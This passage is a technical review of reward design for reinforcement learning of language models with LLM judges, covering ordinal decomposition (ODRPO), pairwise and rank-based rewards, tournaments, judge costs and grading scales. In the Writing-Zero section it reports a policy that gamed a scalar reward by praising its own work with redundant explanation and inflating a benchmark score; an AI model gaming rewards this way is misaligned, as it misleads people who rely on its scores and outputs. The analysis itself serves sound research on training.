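Patel and colleagues designed ODRPO, short for Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization, to limit the damage from noisy ratings without collecting more of them. It treats a rating as a series of tests. A response with a 7 passes the tests "at least 1" to "at least 7" and fails the rest. For each threshold $k$, the program computes a separate advantage and then adds them up:

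$$r_i^{(k)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_i \ge k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\,\frac{r_i^{(k)} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the share of rollouts in the group that reach threshold $k$, $\sigma_k = \sqrt{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}$ is the standard deviation at that threshold, and $w_k$ is a weight. A threshold contributes nothing if all rollouts reach it or none do.

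In a group of four rollouts rated 6, 7, 7 and 9, all pass the thresholds up to 6 and none passes 10, so those thresholds drop out. Three of the four reach 7, so $\mu_7 = 0.75$ and $\sigma_7 = 0.433$, which gives +0.58 to those that pass and −1.73 to the one that fails. Only the rollout rated 9 reaches 8 and 9, so each of these thresholds gives it +1.73 and the others −0.58. With equal weights, the sums are −2.89 for the 6, −0.58 for each 7 and +4.04 for the 9.

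With a mean of 7.25 and a standard deviation of 1.09, plain GRPO gives −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and +1.61, which are the earlier values divided by 2.5. The split changes only the scale here because all three active thresholds have the same standard deviation. In larger groups the standard deviations can differ, and with equal weights, dividing by them gives more weight to thresholds that separate one rollout from the rest. In a group of eight, such a threshold counts 1.5 times as much as one that splits the group in half. This makes the result more sensitive to a single odd rating.

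Most of the protection therefore has to come from the weights. Patel and colleagues' first scheme, Gini weighting, gives more weight to thresholds that about half the group reaches. Their second, Gini-Median weighting, also reduces the weight of thresholds below the group's median rating $M$:

$$w_k = \sqrt{k}\,\Big(0.1 + 4\mu_k(1-\mu_k)\,e^{-\max(M-k,\,0)/2}\Big)$$

Without the exponential factor, this is the Gini weight. The factor $\sqrt{k}$ favours higher thresholds. The next table shows what happens if the first rollout deserves a 6 but gets a 1 by mistake. All the advantages have a standard deviation of 1 within the group, so they are comparable.

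| Ratings | GRPO, and ODRPO with equal weights | ODRPO with Gini-Median weights |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 7, 9 | −1.15, −0.23, −0.23, +1.61 | −1.11, −0.26, −0.26, +1.62 |
| 1, 7, 7, 9 | −1.67, +0.33, +0.33, +1.00 | −1.45, +0.04, +0.04, +1.37 |

Under GRPO, the mistake makes the two 7s count as good answers instead of slightly bad ones, and reduces the advantage of the 9 by more than a third. Gini-Median weighting limits both effects. However, its exponential factor doesn't change thresholds above the median, so a bad answer that gets a 10 by mistake still gets a large advantage.

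Patel and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the split. With three or more reward levels, they show, GRPO's average update need not be the gradient of any fixed objective, so the policy may not be climbing towards a well-defined goal. ODRPO with equal weights does have such an objective. For large groups and levels one point apart, it is the average over prompts of

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\sum_{k=2}^{10}\arcsin\sqrt{P_k}$$

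where $P_k$ is the probability that the policy's answer reaches level $k$. The guarantee doesn't cover the versions they trained. They normalised the advantages over the whole batch and, in one version, weighted them by the group median, and they acknowledge that both steps break the property. The violation under GRPO also shrinks as groups grow.

### ODRPO's results and the comparison with oversampling

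Patel and colleagues trained two policies on UltraFeedback for one pass through the data, with 64 prompts per step, eight rollouts per prompt and one rating per rollout. They applied ODRPO to both GRPO and MaxRL, an estimator that divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. FACTS measures whether responses stick to a supplied document, and AlpacaEval measures the trained policy's win rate against the policy before training. Each cell shows the score in percent without ODRPO, then with Gini-Median weighting.

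| Policy and estimator | FACTS | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 19.0 → 20.0 | 56.9 → 58.1 | 64.8 → 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 14.2 → 16.3 | 53.2 → 57.2 | 66.1 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 12.2 → 13.0 | 55.3 → 56.4 | 65.2 → 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 11.7 → 13.3 | 55.3 → 56.0 | 64.3 → 66.4 |

The paper's headline gains of 14.8% on FACTS and 7.5% on AlpacaEval are relative. They come from the second row of the table and equal 2.1 and 4.0 percentage points. For the same policy with GRPO, the gains are 0.9 and 1.2 points, or 4.9% and 2.1% relative. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the relative gains in the table range from 1.5% to 3.3%. For the 7B policy, plain GRPO also scored higher on average than MaxRL with ODRPO, so the choice of estimator mattered more than the thresholds.

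With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the table has only one result per configuration. The gains over GRPO could therefore be due to chance, although most of the differences are in the same direction. In the plain GRPO run for the 7B policy, reward also dropped suddenly about 60% of the way through, which did not happen in the ODRPO runs. This could mean that ODRPO is more stable, or that the GRPO run was unlucky.

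The source of the gains is also unclear. ODRPO with equal weights averaged 47.8% across the benchmarks, against 46.9% for GRPO and 48.1% for Gini-Median weighting, and had the highest AlpacaEval score of the three. Equal weights often give nearly the same relative advantages within a group as GRPO, but the advantages are larger in groups where the ratings are further apart, much as in Dr. GRPO. A comparison with Dr. GRPO would have shown how much of the gain came from this change of scale.

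ODRPO adds almost no training time. A step took 30.4 seconds with Gini-Median weighting and 31.1 seconds with plain GRPO. To compare ODRPO with repeated ratings, Patel and colleagues trained the 7B policy with 1, 8, 16 and 32 ratings per rollout and used the most common rating as the reward. Plain MaxRL scored 53.2% on AlpacaEval with 1 rating and reached its best result, 54.6%, with 16. Gini-Median weighting scored 57.2% with 1 rating.

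This comparison understates how much repeated ratings can help, because it takes the most common rating, which discards the finer levels and margins that a mean would keep. It also uses only MaxRL, the weaker baseline for this policy. Plain GRPO scored 56.9% with a single rating, more than MaxRL did with any number of ratings. Gini-Median weighting rose to 59.8% with 32 ratings, so the results do not show that thresholds make extra ratings unnecessary.

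This judge wrote no critique, only a short line containing the rating, so its repeated ratings were draws from practically the same token probabilities. The expected score, which the experiment left out, would have given their long-run mean in one pass, with less compute and no sampling noise.

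## Building the reward from comparisons and ranks

Averaging makes a rating more precise, but the judge may still rate poorly. Many judges learn from pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and this training doesn't define what a score of 8 means. So a developer can instead have the judge compare the rollouts with one another and compute the reward from the results.

Ratings may be least informative when the policy is already good. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents, which are models that use tools such as web search and maps, to plan trips and write research reports. As the policy improved, its rollouts grew more alike, and the judge's scores for a group fell into a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. When the judge scored the same rollouts repeatedly, a single rollout's scores varied about as much as scores across the group, so noise could explain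 most of the differences that GRPO was learning from. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same bunching in scalar reward models for generated images, where scores kept rising during training while the images became unnaturally dark.

Token probabilities help little once a judge has written a critique. In their work on Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC), Wang and colleagues trained a judge to label single answers, and 88% of its verdict probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. In their preliminary test, the judge's lead over the scalar reward model mostly disappeared, and the full training runs with 3-billion-parameter reward models gave a similar result. On AlpacaEval2, where an evaluator compares responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4's, the policy trained with the judge won 31.4% of the time and the one trained with the scalar model won 30.5%.

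### From verdicts to advantages

In the basic version of RRC, the judge compares every rollout with every other rollout in the group, and the reward is proportional to the number of wins:

$$r_i = \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbf{1}[o_i \succ o_j]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[o_i \succ o_j]$ is 1 if the judge prefers rollout $o_i$ to $o_j$ and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues set the constant $\alpha$ to 0.1. The program randomly assigns the two rollouts to positions A and B to counter position bias.

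Suppose the policy writes four explanations of why the sky is blue, A to D, and the judge compares all six pairs. If A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D, the win counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their mean is 1.5 and their standard deviation is 1.12, and GRPO uses these to compute the advantages as usual. If the judge instead prefers D to B, then B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, which is a cycle, so no ranking can match all three preferences.

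| Rollout | Wins without a cycle | Advantage | Wins with the cycle | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +1.34 | 3 | +1.73 |
| B | 2 | +0.45 | 1 | −0.58 |
| C | 1 | −0.45 | 1 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −1.34 | 1 | −0.58 |

A single reversed verdict has tied three rollouts and changed all four advantages. To reduce such reversals, RRC can repeat each comparison with new critiques and take the majority verdict. The vote counts also help resolve any cycles that remain. Kemeny's rule, a method from voting theory, chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Because an exact search takes a lot of computation for large groups, RRC uses an approximation that accepts verdicts in order of vote margin, largest first, and skips any that would close a cycle.

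Suppose five votes per pair favor B over C by 5–0, C over D by 4–1, and D over B by 3–2. The program places B above C, then C above D. This puts B above D, so the program ignores the 3–2 verdict for D. The order B, C, D contradicts 4 of the 15 votes, fewer than any other order of the three, and the rewards return to 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. In an ablation, leaving out this repair lowered the AlpacaEval2 score by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

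The constant $\alpha$ matters because policies that reason before answering also earn 1 point for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. If the win count were the whole reward, $\alpha$ would cancel out of GRPO's advantages. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and eight rollouts, the comparisons add between 0 and 0.7 points to the format reward. Wang and colleagues found that performance was stable for $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.5 and declined above 1. They attribute the decline to amplified noise, but a larger $\alpha$ also reduces the relative weight of the format reward.

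### Fixed opponents

In the second version of RRC, the judge compares each rollout with a set of anchors, which are responses that a fixed reference policy wrote to the same prompt before training. The reward is again proportional to the number of wins. The judge never compares the rollouts in a group with each other, so its preferences can't form a cycle among them. The anchors also stay the same as the policy changes.

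Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to save judge calls, but their default of eight anchors takes fewer calls than comparing all pairs only for groups of more than 17 rollouts. At their default group size of eight rollouts, all pairs take 28 calls per group and anchors take 64. They also describe the number of calls for all pairs as growing like $m \log m$ for a group of $m$ rollouts, but their own formula, $m(m-1)/2$, grows with the square of $m$.

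A training run took 10.5 hours with verdict probabilities, 13.2 hours with all pairs and 10.6 hours with anchors, including the time to write the anchors. The anchor run may have been faster than the all-pairs run despite its extra calls because a program can compare a rollout with the anchors as soon as the rollout is finished, whereas comparing two rollouts means waiting for both.

### RRC's results

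The main experiments trained LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, first on 6,000 example responses and then with GRPO on 7,500 prompts. The scalar model and the judge both learned from 40,500 human preferences, and the judge also learned from the annotators' written feedback. The table gives percentage scores for policies that reason before answering and were trained with 8-billion-parameter reward models. ArenaHardV2 contains 500 difficult user requests, MMLU-Redux tests knowledge, and MATH-500 contains competition math problems.

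| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Verdict probability, no critique | 35.1 | 8.0 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| The same, 8 votes and cycle repair | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
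| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| The same, 8 votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

In the paper's headline results, anchors with eight votes per comparison scored 41.3% on AlpacaEval2 and 11.2% on ArenaHardV2, while the better of the two probability rewards on each benchmark scored 35.8% and 8.0%. The eight-vote version made 512 judge calls per group, but one vote per comparison gave most of the gain. On MMLU-Redux, the scalar and probability rewards lowered the policy's score below its level before reinforcement learning, win counts roughly preserved it, and votes raised it slightly.

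The table cannot show whether anchors are better than comparisons within the group, because it has only one result per method and an AlpacaEval2 score near 38% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The advantage of both over the other rewards is more convincing because it appears in every column. It also largely held with a different policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 30.9% on AlpacaEval2 with verdict probabilities and 35.8% with anchors and votes.

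To check whether the extra judge calls explained the gain, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many calls as RRC, using the smaller judge. On AlpacaEval2, averaging the probabilities from repeated critiques gave 30.1%, majority voting gave 32.8%, and win counts within the group gave 36.4%. More calls alone were therefore not enough, and averaging did not produce the improvement its lower noise would suggest.

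But the probability method used all its calls on one opponent, the response the policy writes when it always chooses the most likely token. A slightly better rollout and a much better one may both beat that response almost every time, so repeating the comparison doesn't separate them. Win counts come from comparisons with seven opponents of varying quality. A fairer test would compare ranks with the sum of the judge's pairwise probabilities over the same seven opponents.

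### What happens to the margins

Wang and colleagues claim that win counts preserve margins as well as order, because a rollout that is much better than another beats more rivals. This is true only if some rivals lie between the two in quality. When the verdicts contain no cycles, the win counts of eight rollouts are always 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, however much the rollouts differ in quality.

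The next table shows the consequence for four rollouts with known quality.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 9.0 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Advantage from exact scores | +0.61 | +0.58 | +0.54 | −1.73 |
| Advantage from win counts | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

With win counts, the gap between the second and third rollouts is as large as the gap between the third and fourth. The update makes the third rollout less likely, although it is almost as good as the best one.

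Margins can survive if the judge is unsure about close pairs. The expected number of wins is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wins}_i] = \sum_{j \ne i} P(o_i \succ o_j)$$

Suppose four rollouts have qualities of 2, 1.9, 0 and −1 in log-odds and the judge's verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their expected wins are 2.36, 2.29, 0.98 and 0.37, so the first two are almost equal on average. In any single round, though, one of those two beats the other, and each is about equally likely to win.

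Majority voting discards margins here, as it does with ratings, and with enough votes the counts approach 3, 2, 1 and 0. Cycle repair also discards them, because the program then counts how many rollouts rank below each one, which makes the rewards evenly spaced. Both steps still improved the trained policies, so RRC's gains within the group probably come from a more reliable order. A developer who also wants the margins could add up each rollout's share of the votes instead of its majority wins.

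Comparing rollouts with anchor responses sampled from the reference policy preserves margins better than ranking the rollouts against each other. Two nearly equal rollouts usually beat the same anchors, while a much better one beats several more. The reward then estimates the share of the reference policy's responses that a rollout beats. However, ties return, because eight anchors allow only nine reward values.

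*Pref-GRPO* offers a different argument for win rates. It attributes the darkening images to the way GRPO inflates small gaps between scores, and argues that win rates spread the rewards more widely. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation in either case, so a wider spread before the division doesn't make the advantages more trustworthy. Win counts also inflate small gaps, because in every group they count even a tiny gap as a full win. They help only if the judge orders similar answers more reliably when it sees them together than when it scores them separately.

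### GOPO

If ranks help mainly through their order, a scalar reward model might also work better without its magnitudes. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, tested this idea. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, sorts the rewards in a group and replaces GRPO's advantage with

$$A_i = 2 - \big(\rho(i) - 1\big)\frac{4}{G-1}$$

where $G$ is the group size and $\rho(i)$ is the rollout's rank, with 1 for the highest reward. In a group of eight, the advantages run from +2 to −2 in steps of 0.57.

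In the smallest possible group, which has two rollouts, GRPO already uses only which one scores higher, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out. The size of the score gaps affects the advantages only in groups of three or more.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with each method, then had GPT-5 compare the policies' outputs after equal numbers of training steps. TL;DR is a summarization task and UltraChat is general conversation. Each table cell gives GOPO's average win rate over all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

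| Policy | TL;DR | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% (51–62) | 51% (47–57) |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% (46–60) | 53% (47–60) |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% (52–61) | 53% (46–59) |

GOPO had a consistent but small advantage. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, and at that point GPT-5 rated its outputs about as highly as those of the finished GRPO policy.

Part of this speed may come from larger updates. GRPO's advantages have a mean square of 1, whereas GOPO's have a mean square of

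$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

which is 1.71 for groups of eight. GOPO's typical advantage is therefore 31% larger, which also weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model relative to the reward. Choi and colleagues show that GOPO's gradients are larger and its policies drift faster, and they count this as a benefit. A comparison after equal training steps is then a comparison after unequal amounts of change. A GRPO run with its advantages multiplied by 1.31 would separate the effect of the ranks from the effect of the scale.

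The method suits scalar models because their scores almost never tie. With whole-number ratings from a judge, the program would need a rule for ties. If it arbitrarily ordered eight answers that were all rated 8, it would give them advantages from +2 to −2 at random, and this noise would be much stronger than any useful signal in the group.

### Tournaments

Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to rank rollouts without comparing every pair. Their judge reads two rollouts, including the reasoning and tool calls, and scores each one. It does this in both orders, and the summed scores decide the winner. They tested five ranking formats on Open-Travel, a set of 250 travel requests, with groups of eight rollouts. They measured win rates against responses from strong commercial models. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's win rate was 16.4%.

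| Format | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every rollout against one anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

A Swiss system pairs rollouts with equal records in each round, and double elimination removes a rollout after its second defeat. Both began with random pairings, so two strong rollouts could meet early and one of them could end up ranked too low. Seeded single elimination avoids this by first comparing seven rollouts with the eighth, which the policy generated by choosing the most likely token at every step. The scores from these comparisons determine the bracket, which keeps the strongest rollouts apart until the later rounds. The final ranking depends on how far each rollout gets, and average scores break ties among those that lose in the same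 round.

Seeding therefore came close to the all-pairs result with half the comparisons. But with 250 requests, a win rate near 32% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the order of the best three formats is uncertain. Every format also turns ranks into evenly spaced rewards, so none preserves margins. Kimi K3 reportedly uses a tournament that applies the same general idea at a much larger scale.

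With groups of 16, the seeded tournament raised the Open-Travel win rate to 41.8%, while GRPO with individual scores stayed at its starting value of 16.4%. This contrast exaggerates the value of comparisons, because the judge in the GRPO run received only the final answers, while the tournament's judge also received the reasoning and tool calls. The tournament also used 60 judgements per group, enough to rate each rollout almost four times. On writing tasks without tool use, the gap was smaller, with the tournament averaging 80.3 points and GRPO 73.6.

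### One random opponent

The comparison design that takes the least compute uses one rollout from the group as the reference for the rest. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) developed it for creative writing in Chinese. The method picks the reference at random and gives each other rollout an advantage of +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't, without dividing by a standard deviation.

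One comparison doesn't distinguish a narrow win from a clear one, but over many random choices of reference, the average advantage increases with the rollout's win rate. A single step therefore gives a noisy estimate of the result of comparing all pairs. If the reference is unusually good or bad, nearly all the advantages are the same. The program drops a group when the absolute value of its average advantage exceeds 0.6. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, this would remove about 40% of groups of 16, because wins and losses are balanced only when the reference comes from the middle of the ranking.

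The pairwise judge chose the better text in 57.5% of creative writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the scalar reward model, which was trained on many more preferences. However, the policy trained with the pairwise judge ranked higher on an in-house writing test.

| Starting model | Scalar model with GRPO | Judge with a random reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| In-house model, already trained on examples | 3.69 | 3.93 |

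The base model trained on scalar rewards learned to praise its own work, adding an average of 417 units of redundant explanation per response, compared with 58 for the other policy. Some of its responses also became unreadable. It still scored higher on the public benchmark WritingBench, 8.87 to 8.29. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's vulnerability to such tricks.

The difference was smaller with the more conventional starting point. Human evaluators preferred the judge-trained policy on 28 of 166 prompts, the scalar-trained one on 18, and neither on 120, a lead that could be due to chance. Because the experiment changed both the reward model and the training algorithm, it doesn't show that comparison itself prevented the reward hacking.

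Voting made little difference to the policy. Eight votes raised the judge's accuracy on creative writing from 57.5% to 59.2%, and training with two votes raised the in-house score from 3.84 to 3.86. A rollout had to win both votes to earn +1, so split decisions counted as losses. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a reward of 0 would be better for them.

### What comparisons cost

The table shows the number of judge calls for one group, with one vote per comparison and one presentation order. Using both orders doubles the calls needed for comparisons, and the judge must also read two answers in each comparison.

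| Method | Formula | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating per rollout | $m$ | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| One reference from the group | $m-1$ | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Seeded single elimination | $2(m-1)$ | 14 | 30 | 62 |
| All pairs | $m(m-1)/2$ | 28 | 120 | 496 |
| Eight anchors | $8m$ | 64 | 128 | 256 |

For the small training run with 32 prompts and eight rollouts each, rating every rollout takes 256 calls per step, and comparing all pairs within each prompt takes 896. Eight votes per pair raise the pairwise total to 7,168. A sorting algorithm, whose comparisons grow like $m \log m$, could rank eight rollouts with at most 17 comparisons. However, it saves calls by inferring some results from others, so one wrong verdict could misplace several rollouts.

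### The case for keeping scores

The most practical objection to comparisons is that the same budget could cover several ratings of each rollout, more rollouts or a larger judge. A deeper problem is that a judge's preferences can form a cycle, and the policy can then keep changing without improving. Suppose a judge prefers detailed answers to brief ones, brief answers to humorous ones, and humorous answers to detailed ones. When the policy writes mostly detailed answers, humorous answers win most comparisons, so training makes them more common. Brief answers then start to win, and after them detailed ones.

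Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for rewards that depend on the other rollouts in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. They prove that a pairwise reward can make GRPO's update differ from the gradient of any objective, because of the part of the reward that one rollout gains and the other loses. Removing cycles within each group doesn't fix this if the resulting rankings still conflict between groups. Ratings avoid the problem, even when they are inaccurate, because they put every answer on one scale. Comparisons need not lead to circular training either if the judge's preferences follow such a scale.

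Win counts also don't measure absolute quality. A group of eight answers always shares 28 wins, so its average is 3.5 whether the policy is improving or getting worse. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion for win rates, which have a constant sum, so the average reward cannot rise. A developer therefore needs a separate test to see progress, and cannot use win counts to drop prompts on which every answer is bad.

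Suppose all eight rollouts answer a medical question with dangerous advice. A scoring judge that gives each of them a 1 produces no update. A comparing judge still ranks them, and the top-ranked answer gets an advantage of +1.53. If that answer ranks first only because it is better written, the update still reinforces its dangerous advice along with its writing.

In other cases, learning from the least bad answer helps the policy. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with their tournament without first showing it examples of the travel task. Its score on location searches rose from 0 to 71% by step 160. The comparisons evidently revealed useful differences among rollouts that all failed the final test.

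Fixed anchors provide some measure of absolute quality because a better policy beats more of them, but they stop doing so once the policy beats nearly all of them. If each of eight rollouts independently beat each of eight anchors 99% of the time, all the rollouts would tie at eight wins in more than half of groups. Jia and colleagues rejected responses from earlier training as references for this reason. Wang and colleagues chose fixed anchors because, when opponents improve with the policy, the reward for a response of the same quality changes during training.

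A judge can also compare and score in the same call. The judges in *ArenaRL* and *Writing-Zero* score both answers, so the margin is available before the program reduces it to a win or a loss. However, these scores may not measure the gap accurately. *Writing-Zero* gave its judge less reward during training when it scored the better answer less than 2 points ahead, which encouraged clear gaps even for close pairs.

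## Deciding how many levels to keep

A developer sets the number of reward levels in two places. The judge's instructions set the scale, such as yes/no, 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. The program that turns scores into rewards can then keep every difference or merge scores that are too close for the difference to be meaningful. A judge can therefore score out of 100 while the policy is trained on only three reward levels.

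### What a finer scale can add

Suppose that a judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus noise, rounded to the nearest level, and that the levels are $w$ points apart. Rounding adds a variance of about $w^2/12$, so the correlation between score and quality within a group is roughly

$$\rho \approx \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2 + w^2/12}}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of quality and $\sigma_e$ that of the noise. With the earlier values of 0.5 and 1.0 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the correlation is 0.40 with levels two points apart, 0.43 with whole points and 0.45 with tenths of a point. Ninety extra levels gain almost nothing, because the noise is much larger than the rounding error. If the noise were only 0.25 points, moving from whole points to tenths would raise the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89.

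The formula assumes that the judge uses every level near the answer's quality, but many judges don't. It also applies only to written scores. For a developer who uses expected scores, the scale matters mainly because it affects how the judge grades.

### Controlled comparisons of scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested that effect directly. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on each of three scales, 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, with tasks ranging from rating the similarity of two sentences to judging chatbot answers.

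They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which splits each score into an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and a remainder. With variances $\sigma_\alpha^2$ for items, $\sigma_\beta^2$ for raters and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ for the remainder, the coefficient estimates

$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

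It is 1 when all raters give identical scores. The table compares the average human score with the average judge score.

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
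| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0 to 5 range did best overall and on four benchmarks, but 0 to 10 did best on chatbot answers, the task closest to what a judge grades in reinforcement learning. Each benchmark had 25 items, so a coefficient near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.15. The choice of judge mattered more than the range. On the 0 to 5 range, GPT-4o's scores had a coefficient of 0.816 with the human average, and Mistral-7B's had 0.596.

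Li and colleagues overstate their results when they call 0 to 10 consistently the weakest range. They reran two judges at four sampling temperatures, and 0 to 100 did worse than 0 to 10 in three of the eight tests. The human raters may also account for part of the dip at 0 to 10, since agreement among the six male raters was 0.836 on that range and about 0.90 on the other two.

The results apply only partly to rewards. The instructions allowed fractions on every range, so the experiment compared numeric ranges, not numbers of levels. The coefficient also counts a rater's constant offset as disagreement, whereas GRPO removes any offset that a whole group shares. A range could therefore agree less with people without making the reward worse.

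Rank correlation, which ignores offsets, is closer to what training needs. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare scales of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 across 30 combinations of dataset and judge. Each scale was the best in at least one combination. On every scale, the expected score usually beat the most likely rating.

Changing the scoring scale affects judges differently, even on the same dataset. The next table gives the rank correlation between each judge's scores and human scores on a large set of translations.

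| Judge | 1–5 | 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.141 | 0.180 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.086 | 0.122 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.019 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.014 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.030 | −0.086 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.148 | 0.037 |

Five of the six judges ranked translations better on the longer scale, and Llama-3.1-8B ranked them worse. The best judge of dialogue replies scored higher with 1–5 (0.468) than with 1–10 (0.446). For summaries, the best judge with 1–10 scored higher (0.566) than the best with 1–5 (0.469).

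A developer could choose the scale on a validation set of answers with human scores. Liu and colleagues tried this on 24 combinations of dataset and judge, measuring the chosen scales on separate test data. The average correlation was 0.187, compared with 0.181 for always using 1–10 and 0.149 for always using 1–5. Choosing the best scale from the test results themselves would have given 0.257, but part of that figure is luck, because noise tends to inflate the highest of several results. Giving larger datasets more weight widened the lead over 1–10, with averages of 0.167 and 0.100. Choosing a scale this way seems worthwhile only with many human scores.

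*JudgeMoE* combines judges by multiplying their rating distributions, with weights that a small network sets for each example, and taking the expected score of the result. Over the ten main test settings it averaged 0.383, against 0.341 for the best single judge, a difference that could be due to chance. With six more settings added, the average lead was 0.039 and the evidence was somewhat firmer. A coarse scale hurt the combination badly when one judge was weak. With equal weights, the six judges combined scored 0.002 on translations with a 1–5 scale and 0.150 with a 1–10 scale.

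Neither study tested yes/no verdicts, so the case for them rests on argument. A yes/no question can be more precise than a scale, since "Does the answer explain why the sky isn't violet?" leaves less to interpretation than "Rate the completeness from 1 to 5". Liu and colleagues also point out that with two possible verdicts, the expected score captures the judge's whole distribution, which isn't true of longer scales. The drawback is that the written verdict can't distinguish between two answers that both get a yes or both get a no.

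Describing every level in writing is practical for a five-point scale, harder for ten levels, and impractical for a hundred. Five levels are a reasonable starting point for a judge with clear descriptions and accessible token probabilities, and longer scales are worth testing when written scores tie too often. The evidence doesn't support a universal choice. Both studies measured agreement over whole datasets, where a judge can score well by telling easy prompts from hard ones, but GRPO needs a judge that can separate answers to the same prompt.

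### Many levels from yes/no criteria

A list of yes/no questions combines precise questions with a finer reward. In Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, a language model writes the criteria for each prompt and gives each a weight of 1 for polish, 2 for a significant issue or 3 for a core need. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

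where $s_k$ is 1 if the judge answers yes to criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. The denominator cancels under GRPO, but under Dr. GRPO each criterion counts for less on prompts with longer lists.

With equal weights, $K$ criteria give $K+1$ possible scores. Unequal weights can give more, up to $2^K$ if every combination of verdicts has a different sum. The weights 3, 3 and 1 in the earlier example give six possible totals: 0, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. One published list has nine criteria whose weights add up to 19, and its 512 combinations of verdicts produce 20 different scores. Some lists also contain negative weights. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allows for these by dividing only by the sum of the positive weights.

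How many of these scores occur in practice depends on how often answers meet the criteria. The table assumes that answers to one prompt meet each of the nine criteria independently and with the same probability.

| Probability of meeting each criterion | Two rollouts tie | All eight tie |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 23% | 0.05% |
| 99% | 84% | 48% |

The list still has 20 possible scores when the policy meets nearly every criterion, but the scores bunch near the top and half of the groups carry no signal. A developer then needs harder criteria rather than a finer scale. Scores bunch near the bottom in the same way when nearly every answer fails the criteria.

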